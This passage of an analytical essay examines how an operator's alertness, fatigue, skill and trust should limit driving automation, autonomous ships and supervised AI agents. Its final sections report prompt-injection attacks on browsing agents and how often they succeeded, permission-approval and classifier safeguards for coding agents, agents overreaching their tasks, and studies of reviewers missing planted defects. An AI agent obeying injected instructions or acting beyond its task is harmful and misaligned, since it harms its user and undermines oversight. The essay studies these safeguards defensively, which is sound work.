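How strict the limit should be depends partly on how often the system requests help. With one request every 100 hours, if 0.8% of responses are late, there is one late response in 12,500 hours of operation, and if 15% are late, there is one in about 650. The limit should also depend on the consequences of a late response, since one that ends with the car parked on the hard shoulder is much less serious than one that ends in a collision.

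The system has only an estimate of the operator's state, but the condition can allow for that. Take the imaginary drowsiness detector from earlier, whose alarms were correct 27% of the time. After an alarm, the expected share of late responses is

0.27 × 15.3% + 0.73 × 0.8% ≈ 4.7%

A designer with a 1% limit would have to act on that alarm even though it is probably false, while one with a 5% limit could ignore it. The safety limit therefore determines the acceptable rate of false alarms, so that rate doesn't need to be justified separately.

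The condition is harder to apply to a Level 2 car, which may give no warning before it fails. The time allowed then starts when the hazard comes into view. In the Volvo test-track experiment, drivers had about 3 seconds to respond, and 28% missed that deadline. Because the main cause seems to have been trust, an estimate of s based only on gaze and drowsiness would have been much too optimistic.

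### Three ways to write the rule

A regulator could require a test of the operator's state before the automation starts, a check that continues while it runs, or a limit that tightens as that state worsens.

A starting condition suits skill, which changes slowly enough that last month's test is still informative. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure by Hans and others for adding a new region to a remote driving service. The company tests the connection, the vehicle and the remote operator's performance, and opens the region only if all are ready. Similarly, the classification society DNV GL's measures for controlling the risks of autonomous ships include making sure that unfamiliar tasks don't impair human performance. A starting condition can also cover hours of rest, but it can't detect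 when an operator who started alert is drowsy an hour later.

Attention changes within seconds, so only a continuous check can follow it. Regulation 157 already has such a check for the driver's availability, but a breach leads to a takeover request to the person who has just stopped responding. That may be acceptable when someone has clearly fallen asleep, but it is a drastic response to a slight change in the eyelids.

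A tightening limit suits fatigue better because fatigue comes in degrees. Suppose a car's deadline is simply the time it takes to reach the farthest point its sensors can see, 333 metres ahead. At 120 km/h that is 10 seconds. To keep late responses at 0.8% in the example above, the deadline must stay at 3.33 times the operator's median response time, so the highest permitted speed is

v_max = 333 m / (3.33 × median response time)

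This gives 120 km/h for a median of 3 seconds, 90 km/h for 4 seconds and 60 km/h for 6 seconds. The formula ignores braking distance, and a car doing 60 km/h on a fast motorway is a hazard to the traffic behind, so below some speed the automation would have to become unavailable on that road. Above that speed, a false alarm slows the car but doesn't force a handover.

Engineers already use limits of this kind for failing equipment. Brettin and colleagues cite two examples. In work by Colwell and others, a car with a damaged sensor keeps driving but only within a smaller part of its ODD. In work by Neumeier and Facchi, a remotely driven vehicle slows down when its network connection is poor. Limits can also apply to tasks rather than speed. For example, UN Regulation 171 bans starting a lane change while the driver is disengaged.

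Trust is the hardest to fit into these rules because no sensor measures it. A regulator could instead limit the automation to conditions in which the car can do what drivers tend to expect of it. For example, Ford's cruise control ignored stationary vehicles when the car was traveling above 65 mph. Capping the company's hands-free mode at that speed would have removed one gap between drivers' expectations and the car's abilities.

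| Part of operator state | Changes over | Most suitable rule | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Seconds | Continuous check | Takeover request if the driver ignores repeated warnings |
| Fatigue | Minutes to hours | Starting condition, then a tightening limit | Minimum rest beforehand; lower top speed as drowsiness increases |
| Skill | Months | Starting condition | A practice takeover in the past six months |
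| Trust | Days to weeks | Limit on where and how fast the automation runs | Hands-free mode only at speeds where the car brakes for stationary vehicles |

The examples show what such rules might look like. Nobody has established that six months is the right interval for practice, or how much a car should slow for a given level of drowsiness.

### One operator, several vehicles

A remote operator may be responsible for several vehicles, and a vehicle that needs help may have to wait while the operator deals with another. Response time then has two parts:

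R = waiting time + time to understand and act

Rødseth and Wennersberg think an operator in a shore control centre could very likely take over in less than a minute. They assume a layout from MUNIN, a European research project on unmanned ships, in which each operator looks after at most six ships and passes complicated incidents to back-office colleagues.

The waiting time can easily become the larger problem. Suppose each of six ships needs 10 minutes of help once every 10 hours, at random times, and there is no back office. The other five ships take up 50 minutes of the operator's time in every 10 hours, so when one ship calls, there is about an 8% chance that the operator is busy. With a deadline of 1 minute, most calls that arrive while the operator is busy would be late. Fatigue makes this worse because a tired operator responds more slowly and takes longer over each incident. If each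 incident took 15 minutes, the chance of finding the operator busy would rise to 12.5%.

Real calls won't arrive at random times either. A storm or a network fault can affect every ship at once, but the calculation assumes that when one ship calls, the other five are probably fine. A centre that meets its limit on an average day could therefore fail badly when several ships call at once.

Giving each operator a single ship would remove the waiting but bring back the monotony. Rødseth and Wennersberg advise against having someone continuously watch one ship on which almost nothing happens, and would prefer that the automation call the operator when needed. A sensible workload rule might therefore set a minimum as well as a maximum.

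IMO treats the number of ships as part of what an authority approves. If a centre's operators are approved to control one ship, adding a second may mean reviewing the assumptions behind that approval. Operators with alerts from several ships should also be able to pass some of those ships to another workstation. This is the closest IMO comes to making the operator's workload an operating condition, although it sets no maximum number of ships.

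### The case for keeping the operator out of the ODD

Brettin and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach to Rødseth's. They imagine an automated car that reaches roadworks outside its ODD and calls a remote operator to guide it through. Halfway along, the connection fails, leaving the automation without an operator in conditions it wasn't designed for. Braking in a straight line may not be safe. Several of the same researchers judged it unsafe, under their assumptions, in earlier simulations of an urban road with another vehicle following.

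Their solution is to allow remote operation only where the vehicle has a dedicated system that can bring it to a minimal risk condition by itself, so that its safety doesn't depend on the operator or the connection. They make this argument about mobile networks, whose reliability no vehicle manufacturer can guarantee, but it applies at least as well to human alertness. If a car can always stop safely, a sleeping operator is inconvenient but not dangerous, and the ODD has little need to cover sleep.

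A separate requirement would also keep the ODD simple. Engineers can test a car in 2.5 mm of rain per hour and expect the result to hold for every car of that model, but they can't do the same for tiredness, because the same level can affect two drivers differently. If alertness became a limit of the ODD, a manufacturer might also try to avoid legal liability for a crash by arguing that the driver was drowsy and the car was therefore being used outside its domain.

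The legal worry is a good reason to make the system responsible for checking any limit on the operator. If the car has to check for drowsiness and fails to, the manufacturer can't so easily blame the driver. IMO already expects an automated system to detect whether it is inside its ODD. If no sensor can check a condition, such as over-trust, the automation should be restricted for everyone, as with the 65 mph cap.

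The argument from safe stopping is convincing for vehicles that can stop safely by themselves, but a Level 2 car like the two Fords can't always do so, so it relies on its driver. Even for a capable vehicle, each stop in traffic carries some risk, and Brettin and colleagues acknowledge that a minimal risk manoeuvre can be unsafe. An unfit operator would make such stops more frequent.

The maritime arrangement can meet most of these objections. Each system's ODD would still describe the machine and its surroundings, and the operator's state would go into the envelope for the whole operation. A drowsy operator would then put the operation into a degraded state with tighter limits, much as a failed sensor does. The disadvantage, which Hawkins's guidance raises, is that engineers use the ODD to choose their tests, so they may not test conditions missing from it. They would also have to draw tests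 from the envelope, including takeovers by tired people, or the approval would depend on an untested limit.

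## What should a system do when its operator becomes unfit?

When a car detects that its driver is too drowsy to supervise, the obvious response is to switch the automation off. But that leaves a drowsy person driving alone, with more to do than before. A remote operations centre can pass a vehicle to another desk, whereas a car often has nobody else to turn to. It has four possible responses:

- warn the driver and carry on
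- lock the driver out of the automation, for a set time or for the rest of the trip
- keep assisting while heading for a safe place to stop, such as a service area
- stop as soon as possible, on the shoulder or, failing that, in the lane

Each of them exposes the driver, or other people, to a different danger.

### Driving tired, supervising tired, or standing still

Driving by hand while short of sleep is dangerous in itself. *Waking up to the risks of drowsy driving* (Weast, 2025) cites studies that compare being awake for 17 hours to having a blood alcohol level of 0.05%, and 24 hours to 0.10%, which is above the legal limit in most American states. Police attribute only 1% to 2% of crashes to drowsiness in their reports, but they have no test for it. In a study that filmed everyday driving, the share was 9% to 10%.

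Supervising an automated car while drowsy avoids some of the danger of drowsy driving but adds some of its own. A car that holds its lane won't drift off the road when the driver nods off. But the driver still has to monitor the road, and NASA notes in describing its fatigue research that people who are short of sleep get worse at monitoring an uneventful situation. A drowsy driver in the San Antonio Ford would have stayed in lane and probably hit the same stationary Honda. There seem to be no crash figures that compare drowsy supervision with drowsy driving on the same roads, and which is safer probably differs from car to car.

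Stopping ends both risks, but other vehicles can hit the stationary one, as happened in both Ford crashes. Moments before the Philadelphia crash, another driver swerved around the stopped cars in time, then lost control and hit the roadside barriers, according to the NTSB. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* concerns two Teslas that had stopped completely on freeways before impact. They may have stopped for reasons unrelated to their drivers, but the danger to a stationary car is the same. Stopping on the shoulder is usually safer, if the car can get there without help.

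### A worked example

Suppose the automation is on, the next service area is 10 km away and the driver's home is 50 km away. Let one point of risk be a one-in-a-million chance of a serious crash, on top of the risk an alert driver would run. All these numbers are invented for illustration:

- drowsy driving by hand: 2 points per km
- drowsy supervision: 0.8 points per km
- automation with a sleeping driver: 5 points per km
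- handing over control: 5 points if the driver is drowsy, 1 if alert
- stopping: 10 points on the shoulder, 40 in the lane

Suppose also that after a warning or a lockout, half of drowsy drivers stop at the services and half drive home. The risk after a warning is then

0.5 × (10 × 0.8) + 0.5 × (50 × 0.8) = 24

and after a lockout it is

5 + 0.5 × (10 × 2) + 0.5 × (50 × 2) = 65

The last column of the table uses the imaginary drowsiness detector from earlier, whose alarms were correct 27% of the time.

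| Response | Driver drowsy | Driver asleep and won't wake | Driver alert (false alarm) | 27% chance of drowsy, otherwise alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn and carry on | 24 | 250 | 0 | 6.5 |
| Lock out | 65 | Nobody would be driving | 1 | 18.3 |
| Assist as far as the services | 8 | 50 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Stop on the shoulder | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Stop in the lane | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

When a driver is drowsy but still awake, the best response is to keep assisting until the car reaches the services. When a driver is asleep and won't wake, the best response is to stop on the shoulder. If there is no shoulder, the car should continue to the services only if they are less than 8 km away. Otherwise it should stop in the lane, because the risk of driving farther exceeds the 40 points for stopping there.

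Many Level 2 cars can't take an exit by themselves, so they can only warn the driver or stop. If the driver is certainly drowsy, stopping on the shoulder is better than a warning (10 points against 24). If the alarm is only 27% likely to be right, the warning is better (6.5 against 10). Stopping becomes better when the chance that the driver is drowsy exceeds 10/24, or about 42%.

When most alarms are false, there is a good argument for escalating in steps, because a warning also tests the driver. Suppose that 1% of alert drivers and 20% of drowsy ones fail to respond to it. Out of 1,000 alarms, 270 are true and 730 false, so 54 drowsy drivers and about 7 alert ones don't respond. The chance that a driver is drowsy therefore rises from 27% to 88% if they don't respond, which justifies a stop. A response is much weaker evidence that the driver is alert, since someone can silence a chime and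 remain just as tired.

The lockout does badly here. Even if it persuaded every drowsy driver to stop at the services, it would still score 25, about the same as a warning that persuaded half of them. The lockout makes more sense for a rested driver who keeps texting, because that driver can take over at little risk and having to steer gives them a reason to look at the road.

### What cars do now

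Most manufacturers use several of these responses in order of severity. Mueller and colleagues describe the sequence in the 2020 Tesla Model 3s they studied, which ran software from 2021 and 2022. The car first showed a text message and a flashing blue light, without sound, for up to about 15 seconds. It then sounded one short tone, then two, then a continuous tone as it slowed down and made Autopilot unavailable for the rest of the drive. The car could skip steps, and three times it went straight from the silent message to the slowdown.

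During an emergency slowdown, most systems keep the car centred in its lane, and some cars also call for help. UN rules require the car to come to a controlled stop if nobody responds. But if a drowsy driver wakes at the last tone and takes the wheel, the system locks out the automation, which was the worst-scoring response in the example, and the driver may have an hour of manual driving ahead. A lockout meant to punish misuse applies equally to tired and careless drivers. For a tired driver, it would be better if a car that can navigate waited until the next safe stopping place to withdraw the automation.

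Two incidents involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Level 2 system despite its name, show what continued assistance might look like. OECD's *Tesla's AI Self-Driving System Prevents Accident After Driver Passes Out* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, describes a Cybertruck owner who lost consciousness on a freeway. The car slowed, put its hazard lights on and pulled over. Tesla's own *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Navigates to Safety in a Medical Emergency* (2026) describes a man who developed severe chest pain while driving from Atlanta to Birmingham, Alabama. He phoned his son, who remotely rerouted the car to the nearest hospital. Tesla writes that doctors thought this had probably helped save his life.

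The advice on the same page is for anyone with such symptoms to pull over, stop and call 911. That is sound, because a driver having a heart attack can't supervise anything. People heard about both rescues partly because they ended well, so we can't use them to judge how often this kind of rescue works.

### Do lockouts and reminders change behaviour?

The 14 Tesla drivers in Mueller and colleagues' study had nine lockouts in the first week, then four, two and one in the weeks that followed. In an earlier survey by some of the same researchers, regular users of such systems tended to find reminders only mildly annoying and lockouts far worse, so the lockouts could plausibly have deterred the drivers. But most of the lockouts went to one driver, and the study had no comparison group whose cars never locked them out. The drivers were also learning the timing of the alerts, which would have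 reduced lockouts anyway.

Three of the four drivers who were locked out tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, and two of them did so within 2 seconds at least once. They may not have seen or understood the notice. Either way, slowing the car had not deterred them from using the system, so the lockout prevented use that the slowdown alone would not have.

Escalation had a clearer effect in the moment than over the month. When an alert caught drivers with both hands off the wheel, they took about 2.8 seconds to put one back in both the first and last weeks. But by the fourth week, they let go of the wheel about 1.1 seconds sooner after an alert ended.

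The reminders also drew drivers' eyes away from the road. In the 10 seconds before a first-stage alert, drivers spent 77% of the time looking at the road and mirrors. During the alert this fell to 56%, because they looked at the message on the central screen. The worked example scored a warning to an alert driver as zero, which slightly understates the harm of a silent message that takes the driver's eyes off the road. A sound or a vibration would avoid some of that harm.

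Mueller and colleagues suggest that cars could escalate sooner for drivers with a history of ignoring alerts, though nobody had tested this. Earlier escalation would suit habitual phone users, because deterrence works on choices. A driver who is already tired can't choose to be alert, although the prospect of a lockout might persuade someone to sleep before setting off.

### Tesla's offer to drowsy drivers

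In 2023 Tesla introduced a conventional drowsiness warning. The software used the cabin camera to detect yawns and rapid blinks, considered these together with how the person was driving, and sounded an alert that owners could disable (Morris, 2023). Two new prompts in software version 2025.32.3 instead suggest using Full Self-Driving (FSD). A hacker known as @greentheonly posted them on 11 September 2025, and CleanTechnica's *Tesla Now Recommends Sleepy Drivers Try FSD* (2025) reproduces them. If the driver seems sleepy, the car displays "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD." If the car drifts in its lane, the other prompt offers FSD's help so that the driver can concentrate.

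Both prompts seem to appear while the person is driving by hand. Text in a program's code doesn't prove that any car displayed it, but other evidence suggests that cars did. InsideEVs' *Tessie Always Got My Back* describes a purported screenshot of the lane-drift prompt, with an instruction to pull down to activate FSD. Weast, a scientist at IIHS, treated the messages as real in October 2025, and the congressman who wrote to regulators in September 2026 objected to the drowsiness prompt in particular. So the reports are probably right about the wording. We don't know how many drivers accepted the offer or what happened to them.

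The case for the prompt is that the driver is already on the road and drowsy, so help matters most at that moment. Elon Musk told Teslarati that one reason for hurrying with Autopilot was a crash in which a Tesla owner fell asleep at the wheel and killed a cyclist. Musk believes the cyclist would have lived if Autopilot had been on. In the worked example, switching on the automation cuts the risk from 2 points per kilometre to 0.8.

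Weast objects that the prompt contradicts Tesla's own instructions, which require drivers to pay attention and be ready to take control at all times. A drowsy driver is less able to do either. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't settle which option is safer, because drowsiness also impairs driving by hand.

A stronger objection concerns how far the driver then goes. Take a driver in the example who would have given up at the services after 10 km by hand, at a risk of 10 × 2 = 20 points. If the prompt persuades the same person to carry on home with FSD, the risk is 50 × 0.8 = 40 points. The automation has more than halved the risk per kilometre and doubled the risk of the trip. On these numbers the offer reduces risk only if

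distance driven with automation / distance driven by hand < 2 / 0.8 = 2.5

Musk's comparison leaves this out because it assumes the driver would make the trip anyway. No published figures show how much further drowsy drivers go with automation, but there are anecdotes. A nurse posted a video of herself apparently asleep in her Tesla and asked in the caption how else she would have got home after a night shift. She later said her eyes were open, so the video isn't evidence that she slept, but it suggests she saw the car as a reason not to rest first. According to Popa, one owner who does sleep while FSD is running told NBC News that "the taboo has fallen away" as the system improved. Some pilots also use the autopilot as a backup when sleepy, according to NASA, though an airliner has a second pilot.

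A better prompt would offer help reaching a specific place to stop, such as the next rest area. The car could lower its top speed on the way and end the assistance there. Weast writes that a short nap can help, while loud music and cold air do very little. The car would still need to be able to stop safely if the driver fell asleep before arriving.

Tesla has since gone further. Its September 2026 release notes describe a feature that turns FSD on during manual driving if a collision is imminent and braking may not be enough, or if the system classifies the driver as heavily distracted. Lambert (2026) first reported the feature in *Tesla Full Self-Driving can now take over manual driving*. It resembles the backup system that De Winter and co-authors tested, and it could be valuable for a driver who has just nodded off because it requires no action from them.

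A false alarm is much more dangerous when the system takes over the steering than when it only sounds a chime, because a mistaken swerve could put the car into the next lane. According to Gear Live's *Tesla's FSD Can Now Take the Wheel While You're the One Driving* (2026), pressing the brake during the manoeuvre adds braking but doesn't cancel it, and the driver has to steer against the car with real force to regain control. Tesla had not published an error rate. After the manoeuvre the car continues under FSD, supervised by someone the system may have just classified as too distracted to drive.

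### Who takes the blame?

Suppose a car locks a drowsy driver out of its automation, and the driver runs off the road 10 minutes later while driving by hand. The crash would be recorded as an ordinary one involving a tired driver who had been given several warnings. The record would hardly mention the automation, which may have made the driver drowsier before handing over control.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes a "moral crumple zone", in which a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when the system fails. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone, she points out, protects the technology at the operator's expense.

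One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The stall warning then misled the crew by stopping when the angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading, and starting again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. News reports focused on the pilots' errors, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

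Elish traces part of the problem to certification standards, under which an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can be counted as having failed.

A written condition on the operator's state could shift blame onto drivers. If the manual says that the driver must be rested, every crash with a drowsy driver becomes a breach by the driver, and the manufacturer has no reason to change anything. Even sensible precautions can have this effect. Popa reports that Dutch drivers must pass a tutorial and a quiz before they can switch on Tesla's FSD. The quiz may teach them something about the system's limits, but it also gives Tesla proof that they knew their duties.

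If a car is required to check its driver's condition, it fails that requirement when it keeps running while the driver's eyes are shut, and the manufacturer has to explain why. In the San Antonio crash, NTSB named the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause and the car's failure to detect the Honda as a contributing one. Had a rule required the car to catch repeated glances away, the stored data showing the driver as attentive would have been evidence against Ford's monitoring. The congressman's letter about sleeping Tesla drivers similarly asks regulators to make sure that manufacturers guard against "foreseeable misuse", according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026).

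A duty to check also creates a record that a manufacturer can use against the driver. A driver may learn to ignore reminders that come even with a hand on the wheel, and then miss a real one. A log that lists only ignored warnings will make that driver look reckless. A rule that requires the log should therefore also require manufacturers to disclose how often their alerts are false.

How much blame a driver deserves depends on how much control they had over their own condition. The Philadelphia driver had been drinking, which BlueCruise did not cause, so holding her responsible for that does not mean blaming her for the system's failure. A driver who set off rested and grew drowsy after an hour of watching the car steer had less control, and even less if the manufacturer's advertising encouraged too much trust in the system. Courts can take this into account. CleanTechnica notes that in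 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla partly at fault for a young woman's death and awarded punitive damages. A company that invites drowsy drivers to switch on its automation will find it hard to argue that their drowsiness broke the conditions of use.

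## How would this work for AI agents that a person supervises?

At least one AI company has already made the user's attention a condition of operation. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse websites, fill in forms and send emails for its user. When the agent browsed while logged into a sensitive account, such as email or banking, a safeguard called watch mode came on for the rest of the task. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the agent then paused whenever the user became inactive or moved away from the conversation.

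OpenAI wanted someone watching partly because of prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email so that the agent follows them instead of the user's. When OpenAI tested the model without its other safeguards, it ignored 95% of irrelevant instructions planted on web pages but resisted only 67% of attacks meant to make it fetch private data and pass it on. A user at the screen might notice the agent opening the wrong email.

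Watch mode checked whether the user was present, based on recent activity and whether the conversation was on screen. This is close to the availability test for Level 3 cars, which a drowsy driver can pass by blinking. Someone who moved the mouse while talking on the phone would presumably have counted as supervising.

OpenAI's web browser, Atlas, had a similar check. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* describes an agent that pauses on certain sensitive sites, such as those of banks, to make sure the user is watching. The reviewer in Ars Technica's *We let OpenAI’s “Agent Mode” surf the web for us* asked the agent to collect contact details from a week of emails and saw the warning "Sensitive: ChatGPT will only work while you view the tab." The reviewer had hoped to do something else while the agent worked and thought this rather defeated the purpose.

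Neither product is still available. Atlas was due to stop working on 9 August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* now opens with a notice that the agent is no longer available, though it still includes the old description of watch mode. OpenAI directs users to ChatGPT Work, which its *ChatGPT for your most ambitious work* presents as a way to keep long tasks moving while the user checks in between meetings. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explains that the product's cloud browser asks by default before visiting a new website and has a separate confirmation step for consequential actions. OpenAI seems to have stopped requiring the user to be present and now asks for permission instead.

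### Most digital actions can wait

Most agents easily meet the condition proposed for ships, which is that the automation can cope alone for longer than the operator needs to respond. Unlike a moving car, an agent that has drafted an email or filled a shopping basket can usually do nothing for hours without making anything worse. The user therefore has practically no deadline for responding, and can sleep for eight hours before answering while the agent holds the action.

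Holding every action would make the agent useless, but few actions need to be held. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined nearly a million tool calls, which are single steps such as running a command or sending a message. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that makes 500 calls in an evening would have to hold about four. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the calls one at a time, so the figure could miss harm that builds up over several steps that each look reversible.

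The agent also has to recognise which actions to hold. In OpenAI's tests, ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation before every financial transaction but before only 91% of relevant actions overall. OpenAI considers the 91% figure an underestimate.

Some work can't wait. Anthropic's sample included agents that appeared to be responding to fires, trading cryptocurrency and installing fixes on live websites, although some of these may have been simulations. When an agent is repairing a failed payment system, every minute of waiting costs money. An agent halfway through moving records between two databases may leave both unusable if it stops. Live operations like these have a finite deadline, so the condition applies much as it does at sea. Before it starts, the agent should confirm that someone can respond within the deadline, or have a safe state it can reach alone, for example by undoing the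 half-finished transfer.

Waiting can also make an approval out of date. A deletion that was harmless at midnight could do harm at nine if a colleague has started using the files. The agent should therefore check again just before it acts.

When the deadline is unlimited, a late answer stops being the main danger and a wrong answer takes its place. An exhausted user who clicks "approve" after half a second satisfies any limit on response time. For agents, the useful condition would therefore be one on the decision. With s as the user's state and ε as the largest acceptable share of mistakes, it is

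P(user approves | action is harmful, s) ≤ ε

### How often people click "approve"

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, originally asked users for permission before it changed a file or ran a command. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97 of every 100 requests if 97 were safe.

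In the same article, Anthropic reports an experiment that provides better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

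The testers had no code of their own at risk, so they may have been more careless than they would be at work. The decline is also hard to interpret, because the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Nobody measured how tired they were, so the drop could also be due to habit rather than fatigue. This may not matter much to a designer, since the number of requests already answered is easy to count and seems to be a warning sign either way.

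In another experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who reviewed actions one at a time accepted 96 of the 238 requests (40%) in which the agent was going beyond its task. They did much better than Anthropic's testers, though the tasks were different. Among the study's first 94 participants, those who wrote their own permission rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who reviewed each action.

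People supervise differently as they gain experience. Anthropic found that newer users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and more encouraging than the finding that drivers relaxed after a month with partial automation. But not every interruption is oversight. In 17% of cases, users stepped in because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

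Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time, so repeated approval may come from fatigue or deadlines rather than growing trust. This is a problem for any agent that uses past approvals to decide when it can stop asking for permission, because it would send the fewest requests to people who had stopped reading them.

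Many users turn permission requests off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permissions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved everything automatically. In 31, the request showed a command without showing what it would do to the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

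### What the companies did about it

Anthropic responded by asking people less often. Its auto mode, introduced in March (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026), passes risky actions to a classifier, a separate AI check that allows or blocks each one before it runs. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops and asks the user.

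That last step resembles a takeover request, except that the agent is stopped while the user reads it. If the agent is running unattended, Anthropic ends the process, which is the closest equivalent to a minimal risk condition.

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a similar option in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that gives the final decision to a second agent. When Anthropic ran the testers' dangerous commands through its classifier, the classifier blocked 89% of them, regardless of how long the session had lasted. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. People chose their own mode, so some of that gap may come from differences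 between users and their tasks.

### A deletion at one in the morning

A developer has asked an agent to clear out old test data. At 1 a.m., after about 60 approvals, the agent asks to delete a database called "orders_old". The developer believes it is a spare copy, but a colleague connected the company's refunds page to it last month.

Let the chance that a deletion like this hits something in use be 2%, the cost of such a mistake $100,000, and the cost of waiting until 9 a.m. $50. These numbers are invented, but the testers' results give a rough idea of how often a harmful request would get through. The expected loss is

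chance of harm × chance the user approves it × cost of the mistake + cost of waiting

| What the agent does | Chance a harmful request gets through | Cost of a mistake | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks now | 95% | $100,000 | $1,900 |
| Asks the same question at 9 a.m. | 83% | $100,000 | $1,710 |
| Asks at 9 a.m. and lists what has used the database this week | 20% (invented) | $100,000 | $450 |
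| Asks now, takes the database offline and deletes it after a week | 95% | $1,000 | $19 |

Waiting for a rested user helps, but only a little. The second row assumes that a night's sleep restores the developer to the level of a tester early in a session, which nobody has shown, and even those testers missed five dangerous commands in six. Holding the action is worthwhile if

chance of harm × cost of the mistake × fall in the chance of approval > cost of waiting

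Here that is 0.02 × $100,000 × 0.12 = $240, while the delay costs $50. If the delay cost more than $240, the agent would do better to ask at 1 a.m.

Showing the developer what still uses the database should help much more than sleep would, because that is the one fact that would change the decision. Making the deletion reversible helps most, because if the refunds page breaks, someone can reconnect the database and the company loses only an hour or so.

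The developer's state matters more when nobody can undo the action, such as emailing every customer. In those cases, an agent could use signs of fatigue that don't require a camera, such as the time of day and how many requests the developer has already answered. It could also check how quickly the developer answered, because someone who approves a long command within a second of it appearing can't have read it.

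### Presence is not review

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examines what people do while they check an agent's work. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills completed short programming tasks using a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, a mistake that passed the automatic checks provided. Participants knew those checks covered only basic functions.

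In one task, the code was supposed to total a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge would reveal this defect. To find it, a participant had to either spot the mistake in the code or think to enter a charge with an equal refund and notice that the balance wasn't zero.

| What happened in the tasks with a silent defect | Tasks |
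|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning an example | 23 |
| Tested for a different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |
| Total | 71 |

Participants did something beyond the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 tasks, so they would nearly always have looked engaged. Asking them how confident they were would not have helped much either, because they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect survived.

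Dissanayake and colleagues had participants wear glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded heart and breathing signals. Such sensors work reasonably well in cars, but here none of them gave a reliable sign of good oversight. How people spent their time was more informative. On tasks where they dealt with the defect, they spent 10.8 minutes on average and were not typing for 62% of that time, compared with 5.8 minutes and 43% on tasks where they did not deal with it. Watch mode treated inactivity as absence, so depending on how long it waited, it could have paused the agent on the users who were reading most carefully.

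Programming skill made a large difference. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The overall success rate also depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted, since participants resolved 8% in the hardest task and 75% in the easiest.

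A visible failure may make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the agent's code had openly failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

A better display doesn't necessarily help people judge an agent's work more accurately. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that operates a web browser, each with 12 participants. One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. The researchers then built an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found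 errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

Supervision still has some value. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested web pages designed to trick visitors, for instance with manipulative default settings. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the trick when they were supervising an agent. They also focused on the path the agent had chosen and noticed less of the rest of the page.

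### Autonomy levels for agents

Because the user's skill matters so much, we might expect a classification of agents to mention it. The best-known proposal, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), defines five levels by the user's role. The last column below roughly matches them to SAE's levels for cars.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | Nearest SAE level |
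|---|---|---|---|
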